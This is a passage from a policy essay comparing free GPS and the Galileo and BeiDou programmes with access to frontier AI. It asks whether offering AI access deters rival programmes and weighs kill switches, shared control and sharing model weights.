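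Forecasts of everyday benefits were also generous. The Commission expected half of all trains to carry a satellite navigation device if Galileo operated alongside GPS, compared with a tenth if there were only GPS. ESA's *Market prospects and business opportunities* put the benefits to air and sea transport alone at 4.6 times the cost. These numbers came from the project's promoters, and several governments didn't trust them.

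A defence ministry would do the sum differently. Even if it put the chance of needing satellites that Washington would deny it at only one in a thousand each year, avoiding a loss of €350 billion would justify spending €350 million a year, and losing a war could cost more than €350 billion.

The arithmetic can't separate industrial motives from security ones, and the Commission's own statements combine them. Shortly before the decision of March 2002, it argued that Europe must not remain dependent on an American monopoly and that Galileo would cost no more than 150 kilometres of semi-urban motorway (Times Higher Education, *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*, 2002). The European Commission (2011) was more definite in a staff paper that called independence the main driver of the programme, though the paper also promised large economic benefits.

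The European Commission's reaction to the end of Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civil GPS signal, also suggests that independence mattered a great deal. In November 2000 the Commission noted that the Americans had removed the error overnight, and called it unacceptable that European receiver makers and their customers should have to adapt without notice to decisions taken elsewhere. The change had given them a much better signal for free, but the Commission still used it as an argument for Galileo.

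### Where AI differs from GPS

An AI company can refuse one user while serving the rest. Washington could never do that with the civil GPS signal, because degrading it hurt Americans too and jamming affects everyone within range. A government is more likely to deny a service when it can cut off a single country or ministry without much harm to its own citizens. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was so broad because Anthropic couldn't check nationality at login, but a company can add such a check. Being able to deny access selectively raises p and weakens deterrence. It may also make a leading country more willing to grant access, since it can cut off an abuser later, but that is unlikely to reassure a foreign defence ministry.

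An AI customer might not notice a partial denial. A surveyor at a known point could measure how far the Pentagon was degrading GPS, but many questions people ask an AI model have no known answer to check against, so a supplier could quietly give some customers a weaker model. Regular testing would catch a large drop in quality, but perhaps not a small or selective one.

The supplier of an AI model also receives whatever its users type, unless they run the model on their own computers. A government might accept that for routine paperwork but not for military planning. Even a generous offer of access would then not cover the uses that matter most to the government's security.

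Giving AI away is also expensive. An additional GPS user costs the United States nothing, but Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model, unlike the cost of training it, grows with the number of users. If serving one person cost only a dollar a month, serving a billion foreigners would cost $12 billion a year. A promise of free access to the best models is therefore harder to believe than the promise about GPS, and in a shortage of computing power the leader would presumably serve its own citizens first. Charging for access solves this problem but lets a rival offer a lower price, though a company that earns money abroad also has a reason to lobby against cutting off its customers there.

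Rival navigation systems help each other's users, because each is a backup for the others. A second AI supplier is a useful backup too, as customers who moved from Fable 5 to another American model found. But developers who fear losing a race may neglect safety, and Forethought lists cutting corners and racing faster among the threats that American allies could make to win a share in a leading project. Civilians got better navigation when free GPS failed to deter rivals, but a similar failure in AI could be dangerous. That danger gives a leader reason to offer more than Washington offered in 1998, and gives rivals a reason for restraint that builders of navigation satellites never had.

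Catching up also takes less time in AI than in satellite navigation. Galileo took almost 18 years from the Commission's proposal to its first services, and BeiDou took about 26 from the decision to build it to global coverage, so a state worried about losing GPS in a war had to start building many years in advance. Developers of open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. This makes a rival AI project easier, because its engineers can start from published weights. It also makes one less necessary, because a government worried about losing access to AI can download a model now and keep it, though it needs chips and skilled people to run the model, which will quickly become outdated.

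A lead in AI may also compound. Having GPS never made the United States much faster at building better satellites, and Europe, decades behind, could still produce a service as good. Abecassis and colleagues think that gaps in AI could widen dramatically as models speed up their own development. In their view, the leaders collect the profits that fund the next model, while a country that merely follows them has a whole economy working with less efficient tools and a government that must keep subsidising the effort to stay close.

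A compounding lead affects states' decisions differently depending on how far behind they are. A state close to the frontier has a strong reason to build at once, since waiting may put the leader out of reach. A state far behind may conclude that it can't catch up whatever it spends, and look for the best terms it can get.

The higher cost of competing in AI makes free access more likely to deter rivals than it was in satellite navigation. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, about ten times what Galileo cost in an average year, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training. A rival also needs chips that Washington can refuse to license, whereas the Europeans could build satellites in their own factories.

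The rule gives a rough idea of when such spending would be justified. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* quotes a Commission estimate that 6 to 7 per cent of European GDP, around €800 billion, depended on satellite navigation. If Europe came to depend on foreign AI to the same extent, and losing access cut that output by a tenth, a month's denial would cost about €6.7 billion. To justify paying for one such training run a year as insurance, Europe would have to expect a month's denial every year. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and most customers had substitutes.

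These assumptions are guesses, and a much deeper dependence would change the answer. But the result is similar to Galileo's, in that short interruptions of a commercial service don't justify a frontier programme. Military need, the hope of a domestic industry or the fear of falling permanently behind might justify one.

### The case that access could deter AI rivals

Most states never tried to build a navigation system, and free GPS gave them little reason to, though they may have been unable to afford one anyway. This objection is weaker for AI because an AI programme costs more, which puts more countries near the point where they could just afford one but would rather not. A good offer of access might be enough to persuade them not to build.

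The evidence that free access deters rivals is stronger for private competitors. RAND's 1995 prediction was right about companies. None built a global civil rival to GPS, and the investors who were supposed to pay for most of Galileo's satellites would not accept the risk. Abecassis and colleagues think frontier AI also tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap by comparison.

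GPS kept companies out by charging nothing, whereas the leading AI companies charge and expect to make money, so others keep entering the market. DeepSeek attracted attention partly because it was cheaper. Free open-weight models are closer to the GPS case and might discourage a company from training its own model more than any paid service. Many of the best are Chinese, however, so the deterrence would not necessarily help an American leader.

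Allies sometimes accept guarantees instead of building their own satellite navigation system, as Japan did for many years and Britain did in 2020. But both could rely on more than the free civil signal. An equivalent offer in AI would have to include the strongest models, and the terms on which allies got Mythos in 2026 suggest that Washington is not yet ready to offer that.

The argument that free access delays rivals is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on them giving up. Free GPS helped to slow BeiDou and Galileo, but both were eventually built, so the delay made little difference to the outcome. Delay could matter more in AI. Forethought wants a leading project to have at least a short monopoly so that it can slow down at critical moments, and thinks that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. If the dangerous period is short, a rival that starts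 five years late would miss it.

Free GPS was only one cause of the delays to rival satellite systems, and the AI rival that Washington worries about most has already started its programme.

### The case that it could not

Free access reduces the everyday advantage of having one's own system, but the governments most likely to compete were not seeking that advantage. Russia rebuilt GLONASS and China built BeiDou because they needed a system they could rely on in a possible war with the United States, which no civil service could provide. China adopted its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017 and now spends far more on AI than it did on BeiDou. An offer of access would probably persuade China to buy some American services, as it bought GPS receivers, while its own developers carried on.

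A defender of access can reply that a country gains less security from building its own AI than from building its own satellites. BeiDou gives Chinese forces a signal about as useful as the American one, but a model a year behind might be little use against an opponent with the newest. A rival could therefore spend enormous sums and still be vulnerable, which could make a share in the leading project more attractive. However, the rival could also conclude that it must spend more, and a government that expects a war is unlikely to choose a supplier who may be on the other side.

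Access may also create the competition that the leader wants to avoid, as Lembke thinks the open GPS signal did in Europe. The same could happen with AI if foreign companies build products on American models and then resent the price or the terms. But withholding free access might not prevent this, because foreigners already pay for AI and will come to depend on it anyway. Free access would increase their dependence only slightly, whereas the free GPS signal created most of the market in the 1990s.

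A country leading in AI might also not make a good offer or stand by it. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states controlling frontier AI have little incentive to spread it, and cite nuclear technology and cryptography, whose export governments restricted for security and industrial advantage. According to Forethought, the United States might share anyway because partners would help to pay, their researchers would be more willing to take part, and countries that supply essential chips and machines could guarantee deliveries. These are good reasons for sharing with the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, but they don't apply to a country that has nothing the United States needs or one it regards as an enemy.

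### Alternatives to free access

Instead of improving the free service, a leader could share control, which lowers p, the chance of denial, by giving other states a vote on how the leader uses the system. The best precedent is Intelsat, which kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, but its European members lacked the technology to leave. The satellite navigation cases help little, because Russia offered Europe a share in a failing system and Europe gave China no say over Galileo's security controls. Nobody has yet offered a capable rival real control over a working military system, so there is no evidence of how one would respond.

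Forethought acknowledges that the international project it proposes could be slow and bureaucratic, fall behind its competitors, or make mistakes bad enough for humans to lose control of the AI. It also says that more participants would make secrets harder to keep, and that a single project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would.

Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it stays decisively ahead. This would make competing with it more expensive, but it would also bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over how AGI is developed.

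The plan does least about China, the hardest case. It excludes China from the founding group because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. The plan encourages China to join later, and also excludes Taiwan from the founding group to make that more likely.

A leader in AI could also offer guarantees that it can't revoke. The clearest precedent is the American decision in 2007 to buy GPS satellites without Selective Availability, which no later president could add to a satellite in orbit. That decision doesn't show whether such guarantees deter rivals, because Europe had already committed to Galileo in 2002. Ordinary promises did not dissuade Europe, which chose to build its own satellites even though Washington was willing in 1998 to consider an agreed period of notice before withdrawing the signal.

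The kill switches in Forethought's plan would let a partner stop the leader from using the system against it. They would not keep the partner's own service running, so they would protect it from being cut off only by letting it threaten to cut off the leader in return. Europe's plan to put Galileo's encrypted signal on top of the American one worked on the same principle, and the United States negotiated until Europe gave it up. Washington might resist kill switches just as firmly.

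The switches would also create a new danger. If any government could use its switch alone, a hacker, a panicking official or a government in a trade dispute could shut down a system on which hospitals and power grids relied. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that danger but make the switch less useful to a partner that needed to act quickly.

Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders would protect stored weights better than the copy running in an American data centre, because present systems generally have to decrypt a model to run it.

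Publishing a model's weights is the only existing guarantee of access that nobody can take back. It covers only the published model, since the developer can keep the next one private. It also gives the model to criminals and hostile states, and if someone later discovers a dangerous use, the developer can't recall the copies.

Partners could instead run private copies of the leader's model on their own computers. This would remove the threat of a remote cut-off and keep their queries within their own systems. The nearest GPS precedent is the encrypted military signal, which the United States shares with allied forces. Sharing it seems to have worked rather well in discouraging rival systems. European armed forces showed little interest in Galileo in the 1990s, and Britain decided in 2020 that it could manage without a system of its own. But allied receivers still depend on American satellites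 and American keys, whereas a copied model would keep working without its supplier. There is no comparable experience of a government giving its most capable AI to others.

Each copy of the model's weights would be another target for thieves, and its holder could remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. A partner could also pass its copy on, and Forethought lists selling weights to China among the threats that allies might make. The leader would keep some influence, because a copy loses much of its value when a better model appears, and the partner would need the leader's permission to get that model. A partner that wanted full independence would therefore not be satisfied for long. The leader would also give copies only to governments it trusted, which are mostly not the ones whose programmes it fears.
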